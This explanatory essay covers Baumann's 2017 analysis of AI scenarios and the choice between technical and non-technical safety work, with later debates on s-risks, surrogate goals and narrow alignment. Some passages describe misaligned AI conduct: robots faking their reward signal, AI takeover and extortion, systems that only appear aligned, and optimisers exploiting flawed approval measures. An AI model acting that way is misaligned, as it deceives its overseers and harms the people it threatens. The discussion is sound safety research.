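# Tobias Baumann's "Strategic implications of AI scenarios"

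## What the essay asks and the terms it uses

*Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (2017), by Tobias Baumann, is a short essay about how someone who wants advanced artificial intelligence to go well should spend their career or budget. They might choose technical research on making AI systems safe, or something else, such as policy work or promoting better values. Baumann answers that the choice depends on what one expects advanced AI to look like and how one expects people to build it. In his view, people had discussed such forecasts at length but had often left it unclear what they implied for anyone deciding how to help.

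Baumann wrote for effective altruists, members of a social movement that uses evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help others. He published the essay on 28 June 2017 on his own site, *Cause Prioritization Research* (2017), and it appeared a day later on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. A third copy is on the blog of the Foundational Research Institute, which announced in March 2020 that it had been renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020). The copies are nearly identical, but a summary sentence near the end differs in meaning. In the Forum copy, technical work looks more promising if others "will invest" enough in it, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy has "will not invest". Baumann's argument fits only the second wording, since one more researcher adds less where many are already at work. The Center's copy also has three footnotes, two of which bear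 on the definitions below.

Baumann has a master's degree in mathematics and has worked as a quantitative trader and as a researcher on cooperative AI at University College London (*About Me*). He and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small research organisation, in 2020 (EA Forum, 2020). He introduced the 2017 essay on the EA Forum as "an introductory exploration", which describes it better than the "rigorous analysis" he promises in the text, because it contains no probabilities and no worked example.

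### Five questions about advanced AI

A scenario here is a description of when, how fast and in what form advanced AI might arise, and with what goals. Baumann says there are infinitely many ways to divide up the possible scenarios, and he picks out five questions that people commonly argue over.

Baumann asks when humanity will build general AI, if it ever does. "General" means capable across the whole range of things a human mind can do, unlike a program that only plays Go. Brian Tomasik, whose views Baumann calls close to his own, estimated the chance at perhaps 75 per cent within about 300 years, barring major disasters, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). Baumann warns in a footnote that the question may mislead, because there may be no single moment at which anyone builds AI. He had given a reason a few weeks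 earlier in *Tool use and intelligence*, a published conversation with Lukas Gloor. Machines had recently become good at Go and at recognising images, while common sense and social skills still looked very difficult for them. If abilities arrive one at a time like this, the question has a separate answer for each ability.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human level to AI far beyond it, and here Baumann asks how long it will last. A hard takeoff is fast. For example, a laboratory's AI system might become as good at AI research as the staff, then repeatedly improve its own design and surpass every human expert within weeks. People call this an intelligence explosion. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, which gives laws and markets time to adjust. Baumann asks only about speed, but Tomasik's definitions also cover where the takeoff happens. His hard takeoff happens inside a single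 computer or set of computers, and his soft takeoff is a change in society as a whole. A concentrated takeoff can still be slow, however. Tomasik himself imagines a secret government project, like the Manhattan Project, that advances in small steps.

Tomasik also grants that hard and soft differ by degree, and he suspects it is more useful in practice to ask whether a few developers or society at large will decide how AI turns out. If a few developers will, altruists should try to influence them or the people who direct them. If society will, governance and non-technical thinkers have a large part to play. Baumann's essay addresses nearly the same decision but arrives at it differently.

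Baumann also asks to what extent an AI's goals will match human values. It is hard to write down a goal that does. Tomasik considers telling an AI to take whatever action would most excite the brain region associated with moral approval in some admired historical figure. A capable system might follow this instruction exactly by presenting something that gives the figure an epileptic seizure, which nobody would want. Baumann calls the general problem of making superintelligent AI systems act in accordance with human values the "control problem", and uses "uncontrolled AI" to mean the outcome if nobody solves it.

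Baumann's question about architecture, or how the system is built, comes with two contrasts. The first is between an explicit utility function and a reward module. A utility function assigns a score to each possible state of the world, and the system picks the action with the best expected score. A reward module is a component that sends the system a signal when it does well. The difference can matter a good deal for safety. In Tomasik's invented history of the coming century, military robots learn from reward, and they tamper with their own programming to fake the signal. Later robots have a utility function defined over a model of the outside world. They refuse to fake the signal because they can predict that doing so would bring the world no closer to their goals.

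The second contrast is between "clean" mathematical principles and a "messy" collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's design for a theoretically optimal intelligence, is about as clean as a design can be. According to Tomasik, most AI researchers think even its computable version would take far too much computation to run. A web search engine that owes much of its quality to the number of past searches is nearer the messy end. The distinction matters for planning technical research because a theorem about ideal agents may be of little use to an engineer working with heuristics.

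Finally, Baumann asks whether advanced AI will act as a single agent or whether superintelligence will reside in a distributed system like the economy. Agent-like AI is AI that acts as a unified agent with its own goals. Baumann says that the models of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group working on the theory of safe AI, tend to assume agent-like AI. The passage of the group's agenda in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* supports this. In it, MIRI asks how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that this agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

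Economy-like AI is advanced AI spread over many systems with no single agent in charge. Tomasik pictures it as closer to factory automation or the spread of the Internet than to a robot with a plan. In this picture, people automate one routine process after another, the bots that edit Wikipedia grow more sophisticated, and software as a whole becomes capable of astonishing things. He borrows an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make everyone bow. Industry turned out to be spread over thousands of places and to need thousands of inventions. Hanson thinks one project could not invent superintelligence either.

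Economy-like AI could still be harmful, and people may not be able to control it. Tomasik points out that economic growth has never been under anyone's control, and that efforts to hold a technology back have often failed. Baumann nevertheless holds that the control problem in its usual form does not apply to economy-like AI, because there is no agent whose goals somebody could set correctly.

### Agents and powers

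Whether AI is "agent-like" or "economy-like" is a separate question from how many AI powers there are. Baumann's wording makes the two easy to confuse because it contrasts a *single* agent with a *distributed* system. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* distinguishes scenarios by the number of powers. It contrasts an AI singleton, meaning one AI power without rivals, with a multipolar AI world, in which there are several. Suppose three companies each built an AI agent with its own goals, and no agent could overpower the other two. That world would have three powers, and each would still be an agent. The control problem would arise for each of them, and they might also come into conflict with one another.

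Another of Tomasik's invented histories shows that the two distinctions can vary independently. By 2065 the digital assistants on people's phones do most of what a human assistant can do, and by 2095 they are close to being copies of their owners. By 2110 they run most of the world, which has become too fast for biological humans. The takeoff is soft and there are many powers, yet the assistants are agents throughout, acting on goals they have inferred from their owners. In 2130 the countries they lead set up a world government to avoid costly wars. This brings the many powers under one, but the assistants are still agents. The resulting world does not obviously fit Baumann's fifth question, because it is neither a single agent nor much like an economy without agents.

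In a footnote to the Center on Long-Term Risk copy, Baumann notes that an AI can be spatially distributed and still act like a unified agent. For example, one system might run in data centres on four continents and pursue a single plan from all of them. He also raises the harder question of what it means to say that something "acts like an agent" at all, but does not try to answer it. His conversation with Gloor gives some idea of where he would draw the line. Gloor had cited the extinction of large animals across several continents as an accomplishment of early humans, and Baumann was uneasy with that because he did not think one could model a species as an agent. Humans spread and made weapons, and some animals died out because they were not adapted to the change, without anyone having to plan it. A business firm would be harder to classify, because it has no single mind but does seem to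 pursue profit. The essay gives no test for sorting such cases, so "agent-like" and "economy-like" are best taken as the two ends of a range.

### Five kinds of work, reduced to two

Baumann asks about scenarios because he thinks the answers determine how people should work on the problem. He lists five kinds of work they might do:

- technical research on AI alignment, that is, on getting an AI's goals to match human values;
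- other technical research, for instance on solutions to present-day problems that will still hold up at larger scale, or on preventing the worst possible outcomes in particular;
- philosophical and conceptual work that makes more people aware of the issues;
- AI policy and AI strategy;
- broader and more indirect efforts, such as improving international cooperation or spreading altruistic values.

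The "worst possible outcomes" are Baumann's chief concern, and the risk of them is usually called s-risk, short for suffering risk. In a 2017 talk in Boston, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published as *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than Earth has contained so far. Baumann's examples in *S-risk FAQ* (2017) include an AI that simulates people in such detail that they can suffer, perhaps to predict what humans would do in a conflict, and the spread of wild animal suffering to other planets, which would not require AI. S-risks differ from extinction risks because an empty universe, though a catastrophe on many views, would contain no suffering.

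People who prioritize s-risks often hold some form of suffering-focused ethics. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) uses this as an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, most of which allow that other things matter too. One such view is negative utilitarianism, which in its pure form counts only the reduction of suffering. Baumann complained that people sometimes equate it with suffering-focused ethics as a whole (*AMA*, a question session on the EA Forum, 2020). The 2017 essay does not depend on any of these views. Baumann states his own priority in one paragraph and addresses the rest to anyone who wants to shape advanced AI for the better.

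To keep the problem manageable, Baumann asks only whether people should work on AI in a technical or a non-technical way, instead of assessing five kinds of work against five open questions. Technical work is research on how to build and train AI systems so that they behave safely. Non-technical work includes policy, strategy, international cooperation and spreading altruistic values. He believes this division is the most useful for guiding action, though he does not argue for it. His belief seems reasonable, because writing mathematical papers on alignment requires different training and employers from advising a ministry, and switching after ten years is hard. Moving from one technical problem to another is usually easier.

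The simplification puts research on aligning AI with human values in the same category as research on preventing the worst outcomes, though Baumann would later treat the two as distinct. Philosophical work fits neither category well, since some of it is meant to raise awareness and some, like MIRI's research on decision theory, is close to mathematics. But the simplification means that a reader with views on all five scenario questions needs to draw only three things from them: whether the control problem is central, how much technical work other people will do anyway, and how clearly anyone can foresee the form that AI will take.

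## How to choose between technical and non-technical work

Baumann considers technical work valuable if there are clearly stated, solvable technical problems whose solution is essential for a good outcome. The control problem is the most common candidate, so he first asks whether it is central.

### Is the control problem central?

Baumann lists three views that support technical work. The first is that uncontrolled AI is the default outcome, or at least fairly likely. Technical work would then have great influence over the far future, while much non-technical work would become pointless. Someone who spends twenty years persuading people to care about animals has achieved little if an AI that ignores human values then takes over. The second is that a hard takeoff is likely. Baumann thinks this goes together with uncontrolled AI, and it might also leave humans "out of the loop" before non-technical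 methods could work. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law cannot respond in time to a change that takes three weeks. The third is that nobody can rule out very short timelines. If advanced AI comes as a surprise, few people will have worked on safety beforehand, and each of them will have had more impact. This last point is about neglectedness, meaning how little work others do on a problem, which comes up again below in an argument that conflicts with Baumann's conclusion.

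The case for technical work is weaker if the technical problem is easier than it looks, or if the worst dangers lie in security, failures of coordination and selfish values. For example, solving the control problem would not stop two governments from fighting a war with AIs that do exactly what they are told.

Economy-like AI also weakens the case for technical work. It has no single agent to control, and Baumann adds that its gradual development would be hard to steer, as industrialisation arguably was. An engineer in 1800 could hardly have kept children out of factories by redesigning the loom, but factory laws later helped. In a footnote to the Center on Long-Term Risk copy, Baumann suggests that technical researchers could still work on security, or on the subtopics that matter most for preventing the worst outcomes.

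### The "event horizon"

People often argue that an agent-like superintelligence would emerge eventually, even if AI takes another form at first. Baumann thinks this is likely but not certain. He doesn't think it makes the control problem central, because in his view people can directly shape only the first kind of advanced AI.

If economy-like AI comes first and agent-like AI second, the economy-like systems will already be driving technical progress by the time anyone builds the agents. Baumann expects these systems to be intellectually superior to humans by many orders of magnitude. They will determine how the agents work, and they could probably work out for themselves anything in an alignment paper from 2017. He therefore calls the first transition a possible "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.

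Baumann's conclusion holds only if there is a long gap between the two transitions, so that agents come late. In a soft takeoff, AI might be only somewhat more capable than people for years. If a company built a powerful agent during those years, humans could still influence its design, and earlier alignment research could still apply to it. The conclusion also concerns only direct influence. People might affect later agents indirectly, through the laws and values they pass on to the first systems, which gives non-technical work a purpose in an economy-like world.

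### How much technical work will others do anyway?

Baumann expects others to do a great deal of safety work if timelines are long, if takeoff is soft or if AI is like the economy, and he compares the possible scale to the attention climate change receives. As companies use AI in more industrial settings, large failures will become dangerous or costly, and customers or regulators will force the industry to make its products safe. An "AI Sputnik moment" might also alarm governments into spending heavily, as the Soviet satellite did in 1957. Effective altruists have much less money and far fewer people than governments and large companies, so their extra technical work would add little in these scenarios. Baumann suggests they might do more through AI policy, or by spreading altruistic values among AI researchers.

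Tomasik had made a similar prediction in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote in 2014 that early work on AI risk was worthwhile but not astronomically valuable, partly because society would "pick up the slack" as the topic became prominent. In February 2015 he added that a wave of publicity had followed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, far sooner than he had imagined. This publicity supports the general idea, although more publicity doesn't necessarily mean more safety research.

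Help might also come from people cleverer than anyone alive now. Baumann mentions emulations (working copies of human brains on computers) and iterated embryo selection (selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations in a laboratory). If either arrives before strong AI, the enhanced minds will probably work on safety too, and do it better. He regards blogs and online forums as a weak form of enhancement because they help people exchange ideas. Even without any of this, later researchers would have an advantage because they would be closer to the problem.

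Baumann makes two exceptions. The first is for topics that would stay neglected no matter how much money arrived. Companies have a commercial reason to stop a delivery robot from hitting pedestrians, but not to study every danger, and Baumann counts preventing s-risks, his own interest, among the topics that few others will take up. The second is for the possibility that safety methods stop working once AI passes some level of capability. For example, a company might keep a system safe by having engineers check its plans. That works only while the engineers can understand the plans, so years of spending on better checking might not help with the later problem. Baumann says it is unclear to what extent this is true. If most commercial methods fail in this way, the total amount of safety work is a poor guide to how much useful work others are doing.

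### How well can anyone foresee the form AI will take?

Researchers cannot identify useful technical measures without a fairly good model of the system they want to make safe. The more uncertain they are about timing, architecture and other aspects of AI, the weaker the case for technical work. Baumann admits that deep uncertainty affects other approaches too, and may even be a reason not to focus on AI at all, but he thinks it affects technical work more. This seems right, because a treaty that gives inspectors access to data centres could be useful for many kinds of AI, while a technical result often applies to only some designs.

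Technical work therefore looks better if the control problem is pivotal, if others "will not invest" enough in it, and if we have a clear picture of what AI will look like. The "not" is missing from both the Forum copy and a mirror of it, so a fault in one stored page is unlikely to explain the omission.

The answers are related. Long timelines weaken the case for technical work, both by giving others more time to work on safety and by making the eventual systems harder to foresee. Short timelines strengthen it in both respects, provided that advanced AI resembles the systems people already have.

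### Baumann's own forecast and advice

Like Tomasik, Baumann leans towards a soft takeoff, relatively long timelines and distributed, economy-like AI. He expects AI to surpass humans in one domain after another. A reader of the Forum post objected that a system with superhuman skill at software development might quickly become superhuman at everything else. Another reader replied that programming well across all domains may already require general intelligence.

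Tomasik gives more detailed reasons for expecting a soft takeoff. He argues that almost all past advances in AI came in tiny steps and that computing power limits what any single insight can achieve. He also examines a simple mathematical argument for an intelligence explosion. While humans do the research, the intelligence of AI systems, *I*, grows by a constant amount each year (d*I*/d*t* = *c*), in a straight line. Once AI systems improve themselves, *I* grows in proportion to its current level (d*I*/d*t* = *kI*), which makes the growth exponential. Tomasik replies that the outcome depends on the constants. If *I* starts at 100, and human researchers would add 10 points a year while self-improving AI would grow at 2 per cent a year, the exponential curve would need about 133 years to catch up with the line. He also doubts that growth must be proportional to intelligence, because the problems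 may get harder as well. He is more troubled by the speed of digital minds, because a human-level AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers.

If Baumann's forecast is right, all three answers count against technical work. The control problem is less central, others will do plenty of safety work, and the systems in question are far off and hard to picture. Yet he is only "mildly sceptical" about technical work on the control problem as the best way to shape AI, and he still considers it a viable option. Many experts disagree with his forecast, so he cannot be very confident in it. Technical work also has the indirect benefit of encouraging AI researchers to take safety seriously.

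Baumann advises the effective altruism movement to pursue several approaches, with each person considering what they are comparatively good at and what the movement lacks. He thought non-technical work on AI was somewhat neglected in 2017, and noted that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours tended to agree. He also recommends building expertise and credibility in the AI community, because influence there would be useful in any scenario. For example, a mathematician who takes a job at an AI laboratory can later advise on policy if alignment turns out to be a minor issue. This may be the safest advice in the essay, though it leaves open when people should shift from building credibility to using it.

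### Betting on the less likely scenario

In an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group within effective altruism, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected far more safety work under a slow takeoff, perhaps hundreds of times the previous total, but they drew a different lesson. They concluded that researchers should generally direct today's safety work at *fast* takeoff, because extra work achieves more when less other work is done. This applies even to someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely.

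The numbers below test how far this conflicts with Baumann's scepticism. They are an illustration, not Baumann's.

| | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Units of technical work by others | 1,000 | 10 |
| Value of one more unit of technical work | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Value of one more unit of non-technical work | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The example values one more technical unit at 1 divided by the total. This follows from Cotton-Barratt's rule that the expected benefit often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, which he carries over in *Areas of endeavour* from his earlier work on problems of unknown difficulty. Under this rule, each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. Going from 10 units to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single unit is worth about a hundred times more in the first case.

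The expected values are:

- technical work: 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0208;
- non-technical work: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0082.

Technical work scores about two and a half times as high as non-technical work, even though non-technical work is ten times as valuable in the scenario that will probably happen. About 96 per cent of the score for technical work comes from the hard takeoff scenario. Someone who shares Baumann's forecast can therefore still have good reason to do technical work.

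So far the example assumes that today's research will fit the AI that people build. If it fits with probability *q*, and is otherwise worthless, the score for technical work falls to 0.0208*q*. Non-technical work then scores higher if *q* is below about 39 per cent. The fit matters almost entirely after a *hard* takeoff, where nearly all the research's value lies. This is a problem for Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice, because if a hard takeoff came from some unexpected insight, the resulting AI might be the kind that current researchers are least able to foresee.

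The result also depends on the probability of a hard takeoff. If it is below one in twelve, non-technical work is the better choice even if the technical research is certain to fit. Tomasik made this objection to Cotton-Barratt and Ord without the numbers, saying that hard takeoffs may be too improbable to deserve the highest priority. He added that studying likely outcomes helps people compare AI with other ways of shaping the future, such as international relations, while studying an unlikely one mostly does not. He also thought it more important to improve estimates of the outcomes' probabilities than estimates of their value. As an example, he said medieval philosophers would have achieved more by asking whether God exists than by calculating which act of worship would please him most.

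Ten units of work may also be far too few. If the control problem needs at least 500, adding an eleventh achieves nothing. A reader raised a similar worry under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, and the reply was that it calls for only a modest adjustment, since nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is. That seems fair while the difficulty is unknown, but strong evidence that the problem is very hard would weaken the case for betting on a hard takeoff.

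Cotton-Barratt and Ord also say that assuming a fast takeoff may be reasonable when doing technical research, but is a mistake when choosing a strategic direction, because such choices can change how likely a fast takeoff is. They want people to push towards a slow takeoff where they can. The table holds the probabilities fixed, so it leaves out the value of a policy adviser helping to slow the takeoff. Choosing between technical and non-technical work is a choice of strategic direction, so on this question Cotton-Barratt and Ord are closer to Baumann than the arithmetic suggests.

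Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes a related calculation about timelines rather than takeoff speed. The researchers accept that short timelines are more neglected, but argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. They estimate that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI fully automates AI research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the later case would therefore need to cut it by up to about 1.5 points in the earlier one to do as much good. The researchers think that people who can start research at once probably can make this larger difference, while funders should focus on timelines nearer to 2035. They also think that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-enabled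 coups, should tentatively plan for even longer timelines. They say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. If outcomes after a soft takeoff were also worth 50 per cent more in the example above, the required chance of a fit would rise from 39 to about 58 per cent.

### Does a slow takeoff make alignment research less urgent?

The example gives technical work very little value under a soft takeoff, and some people would dispute that. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Addison (2021) asked the EA Forum what to do if the fast takeoff he had long expected did not happen. Steven Byrnes, who disclosed that he does alignment research, replied that it is a top priority whether takeoff is fast or slow.

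Byrnes pointed out that scientists are pursuing many different research programmes that might lead to general AI. Alignment researchers could find out which of these is safest and persuade the field to favour it, but only while the others are at an early stage. Once the source code of a powerful system is on the Internet, nobody can stop people from using and improving it. He also argued that more time does not guarantee a solution, since engineers can have faulty software for years without knowing how to fix it. Even after someone finds a solution, companies and governments may take years or decades to agree to adopt it. He thought a takeoff lasting a century would probably leave enough time, but one lasting ten years might not.

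Baumann's first point is a problem for his second question, because it means early and late work are not interchangeable. Ord (2014) had similarly argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that some work is better left until people can see the problem clearly, while work that sets the course of a field is most valuable at the start. If 990 of the 1,000 units under a soft takeoff arrive after the field has settled on a design, they cannot replace research that would have led the field to choose a safer one.

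Addison agreed that technical safety remained a top priority, but expected the technical problem to be easier when people have more than one attempt, and competitive pressure to cut corners to be worse. Byrnes answered that this pressure is itself a reason for technical work. Competing companies might all accept safety measures that add 1 per cent to the cost of training a system, but probably not measures that take a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of testing. Research that reduces the resources and time that safety requires would therefore make the policy problem easier too, a connection that Baumann's division into technical and non-technical work tends to hide.

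Magnus Vinding, Baumann's co-founder at the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues in the opposite direction in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022). He thinks altruists sometimes move too quickly from believing that AI will dominate the future to concluding that technical research on fast takeoff is the best way to help. He says AI could take many decades or even centuries to become dominant, and that fast growth could still be spread across a whole economy of machines.

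Vinding also doubts that fast or concentrated scenarios deserve extra weight because of higher stakes. A slow process could also lock in society's values permanently, and people may have a better chance of succeeding in it without causing accidental harm. Influencing the one system that eventually gains power may require knowing in advance which system that will be, and someone who devotes a career to the wrong company's AI may achieve almost nothing. Institutions and shared values can affect many AI systems and people at once by changing the laws and norms they act under. Vinding therefore favours improving these, along with building up money and a movement that can act later with better information. He does not claim that technical safety or AI governance is a waste of effort.

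If we accept the other numbers in the illustration, the value of non-technical work under a soft takeoff would have to be about 0.026, rather than 0.01, for the two kinds of work to be equally valuable. Vinding gives reasons to think this value is higher than people assume, but he doesn't estimate how much higher.

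## What changes when the goal is to reduce suffering

Baumann says in one paragraph of the 2017 essay that the right kind of work depends on a person's goals as well as their forecasts. He thinks his focus on s-risks "may lead to slightly different strategic conclusions". His one example is that fewer people will work on the issues that matter most to him.

The essay does not compare how much suffering to expect in each scenario, and someone who shares Baumann's priority of reducing suffering needs that comparison. An uncontrolled AI that wiped out all life would not cause an s-risk if it left nothing that could suffer. But if people solved the control problem and then used AI to run factory farms on thousands of planets, the result would be an s-risk. Someone could answer Baumann's three questions, about control, other people's work and foresight, and still not know which of these futures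 to worry about. He went further in several later posts.

### Worst-case AI safety

Baumann calls technical work aimed at preventing s-risks "worst-case AI safety." In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he contrasts the alignment problem of designing an AI that reliably pursues human values with the problem of designing one that reliably avoids causing vast suffering.

Baumann describes two dangers. One is that an AI creates suffering as a means to its ends, for instance by experimenting on simulated minds. The other is conflict, in which an AI might threaten to do something terrible unless another AI or a government gives in, and then carry out the threat. Designers would therefore need to make their own AI a poor target for extortion and stop it from extorting others. Baumann considers these two tasks about equally important at first sight.

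Worst-case safety overlaps with "fail-safe" design, which is meant to keep a failed attempt at alignment from causing harm. But extortionists could also target an AI that does exactly what its owners want, so some worst-case safety work concerns successfully aligned systems.

Baumann recommends this work mainly because it is neglected. Commercial pressure favours alignment, since few people will buy a powerful AI system that doesn't reliably do what they want. He sees no similar pressure to take precautions against s-risks, and doubts that they will ever become mainstream. The reasoning that made him sceptical about technical work on the control problem therefore supports technical work on s-risks.

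Baumann also thinks worst-case safety may be somewhat easier than alignment, because preventing a few specific outcomes is less ambitious than giving an AI the whole of human values. But the advantage could be small if the hard part is getting any reliable guarantee about a powerful system. Like early alignment research, early worst-case research could become useless if the technology changes.

### Surrogate goals

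One of Baumann's more developed proposals is the surrogate goal, an idea he credits to Caspar Oesterheld. A surrogate goal is an extra, harmless goal that an AI has so that people or other AIs will threaten that goal instead of something that matters.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him. Alice, a competitor, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore instructs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she loses $100 and Bob is unharmed.

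A made-up example shows why Alice might go along with this. Suppose the market is worth $300 to either of them, the adverts would do $500 of damage, the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats, and Alice always carries out the threats it refuses.

| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to run adverts | 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140 | 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $500 = $380 |
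| Threat to burn money | 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140 | 0.6 × $300 = $180 |

Alice does equally well either way, and Bob loses $200 less. But the agent must respond to both threats alike. If it gave in to only 30 per cent of threats to burn money, Alice would gain $20 on average from making them, and would go back to threatening adverts. Even when the responses match, she has no reason to switch. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of adverts, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, he has changed how his agent handles an ordinary threat without any benefit.

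A surrogate goal only removes the harm when someone carries out a threat. It does not stop extortion, so Bob still loses the market 60 per cent of the time. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann acknowledges this limit and sets out several conditions for the idea to work. His example is a person who fears death threats and so adopts a strong aversion to any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the aversion does not interfere with ordinary life. But the threatener must believe that the aversion is real, and threatening to make the sphere should be about as attractive as threatening to kill. This balance is hard to achieve because death threats are illegal and platinum spheres are not, and because the price of platinum may change. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that each side may lack information about how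 attractive the different threats are.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. A simple prompt explaining the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate prompts. With the three prompts, the model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

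The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In another 1,216 scenarios, the models could stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would make no difference here. With the three-step method, the models' chance of intervening changed by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points after fine-tuning.

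The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old, and newer ones may well do better. A larger limitation is that the experiment measured only how the target responds, not whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. In addition, the agents could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could answer the attack adverts with its own, it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be.

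The example also raises doubt about whether surrogate goals are neglected. Bob saves $200 on average, so companies whose agents face extortion might pay for surrogate goals without altruists' help. They would have less reason to protect outsiders, such as simulated minds that a threatener might torture, so Baumann's argument seems stronger for threats against outsiders than for ordinary commercial threats.

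### Why Baumann expects narrow alignment

In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, Baumann (2018) argues that advanced AI systems will probably behave broadly as their human operators intend, which he calls narrow alignment. A narrowly aligned system can still have occasional faults, as present-day software does, and its operators need not have good intentions.

He gives three reasons. First, AI may arrive gradually or be spread over many systems, so people could test each system and fix problems as they appear instead of having to solve everything in advance. Second, as he predicts earlier, others will spend heavily on safety. Third, he expects this spending to solve alignment because engineers can choose an AI's internal structure and goals, which no employer can do with a human employee. Engineers also need only one successful approach, and nobody is trying to stop them from finding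 it.

His third reason is that some existing approaches look promising even for a single superintelligent agent. Powerful learning systems could learn what people approve of without anyone having to write it down. For example, a neural network could take a description of an outcome and predict how much the operator would approve of it, and another system could search for outcomes with high scores. The network's model of human values might be flawed, but Baumann thinks it would easily learn that people dislike manipulation and irreversible decisions. The AI would then keep consulting its operator, who could correct the remaining mistakes.

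Based on his own reasoning, Baumann put the chance of narrow alignment at about 90 per cent, but he lowered this to about 80 per cent because other thoughtful people were less confident. In the EA Forum discussion, Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, compared these figures with an estimate by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the risk of a serious AI catastrophe within 100 years was 1 to 10 per cent. Baumann found Wiblin's estimate surprisingly low. Despite his confidence in narrow alignment, he thought the chance of something going wrong was plausibly above 50 per cent once he included changes in values, security problems and failures of cooperation.

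### Objections to the forecast

Wei Dai disputed each of the three reasons. He argued that spreading AI over many systems does not make it safer, because an economy of AIs would be harder to steer towards human values than one agent or a few. People may think otherwise because they associate "distributed" with "gradual", but he thought a fast, distributed takeoff would be no safer than a fast, centralised one.

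Baumann replied that a fault in one of many systems would not let it take over the world, so people would have time to react. He agreed that aligning the whole economy might be very difficult. He added that, from a suffering-focused perspective, distributed AI seems worse than a single system that quickly takes over, because a single system is less likely to end up in conflict. This comparison supplies part of the ranking missing from the 2017 essay, and it is uncomfortable because Baumann expects AI to be distributed. It also gives suffering reducers a possible reason to support alignment research. Wei Dai had suggested that such research is valuable partly because it would let people build unified agents safely and so avoid an uncontrollable AI economy, but Baumann did not take up that suggestion.

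Wei Dai's second objection was that more researchers may not produce alignment sooner. If the solution takes ten two-year steps that must be done in order, hiring a thousand people in year 18 would not help much, but starting two years earlier would bring the solution forward by two years. Baumann thought that people could do much of the work in parallel, and that later researchers would know more about the AI systems involved. He asked for an example of a new technology whose safety work had to be done in sequence, and nobody in the thread offered one. That is some evidence for his view, though few earlier technologies resemble superintelligent AI.

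The objection about profit seems stronger. Wei Dai pointed out that a company can make money from an AI that doesn't share its owner's goals, as long as rewards and punishments give it a reason to be helpful for now, much as employers do with staff who work only for the pay. Baumann answered that an owner who cares only about quick profit is a problem of cooperation, not of narrow alignment. An owner who cares about the long term would want a system that stays aligned, and developers would have a reason to supply it. But he conceded that buyers may be unable to tell whether a system is aligned or only appears to be. If they can't, the commercial pressure behind his second reason could lead developers to build AI that only appears aligned.

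Baumann's third reason held up least well in the discussion. Wei Dai doubted that an AI could learn the difference between helping and manipulating from human examples, because people have learned to recognise manipulation only by other people. Baumann still had the intuition that the distinction has a fairly simple core, but could not say what that core was. Adam Gleave, a machine-learning researcher, shared the general optimism but raised a technical problem: a system that searches for outcomes with high predicted approval will also find outcomes for which the prediction is wrong. In experiments at the time, systems trained this way often scored well on the learned measure but worse than random on the true one. Better learning methods would improve the predictions, but would also make the system better at finding their errors. Baumann did not reply to Gleave in the thread.

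### From "probably aligned" to "plan for aligned"

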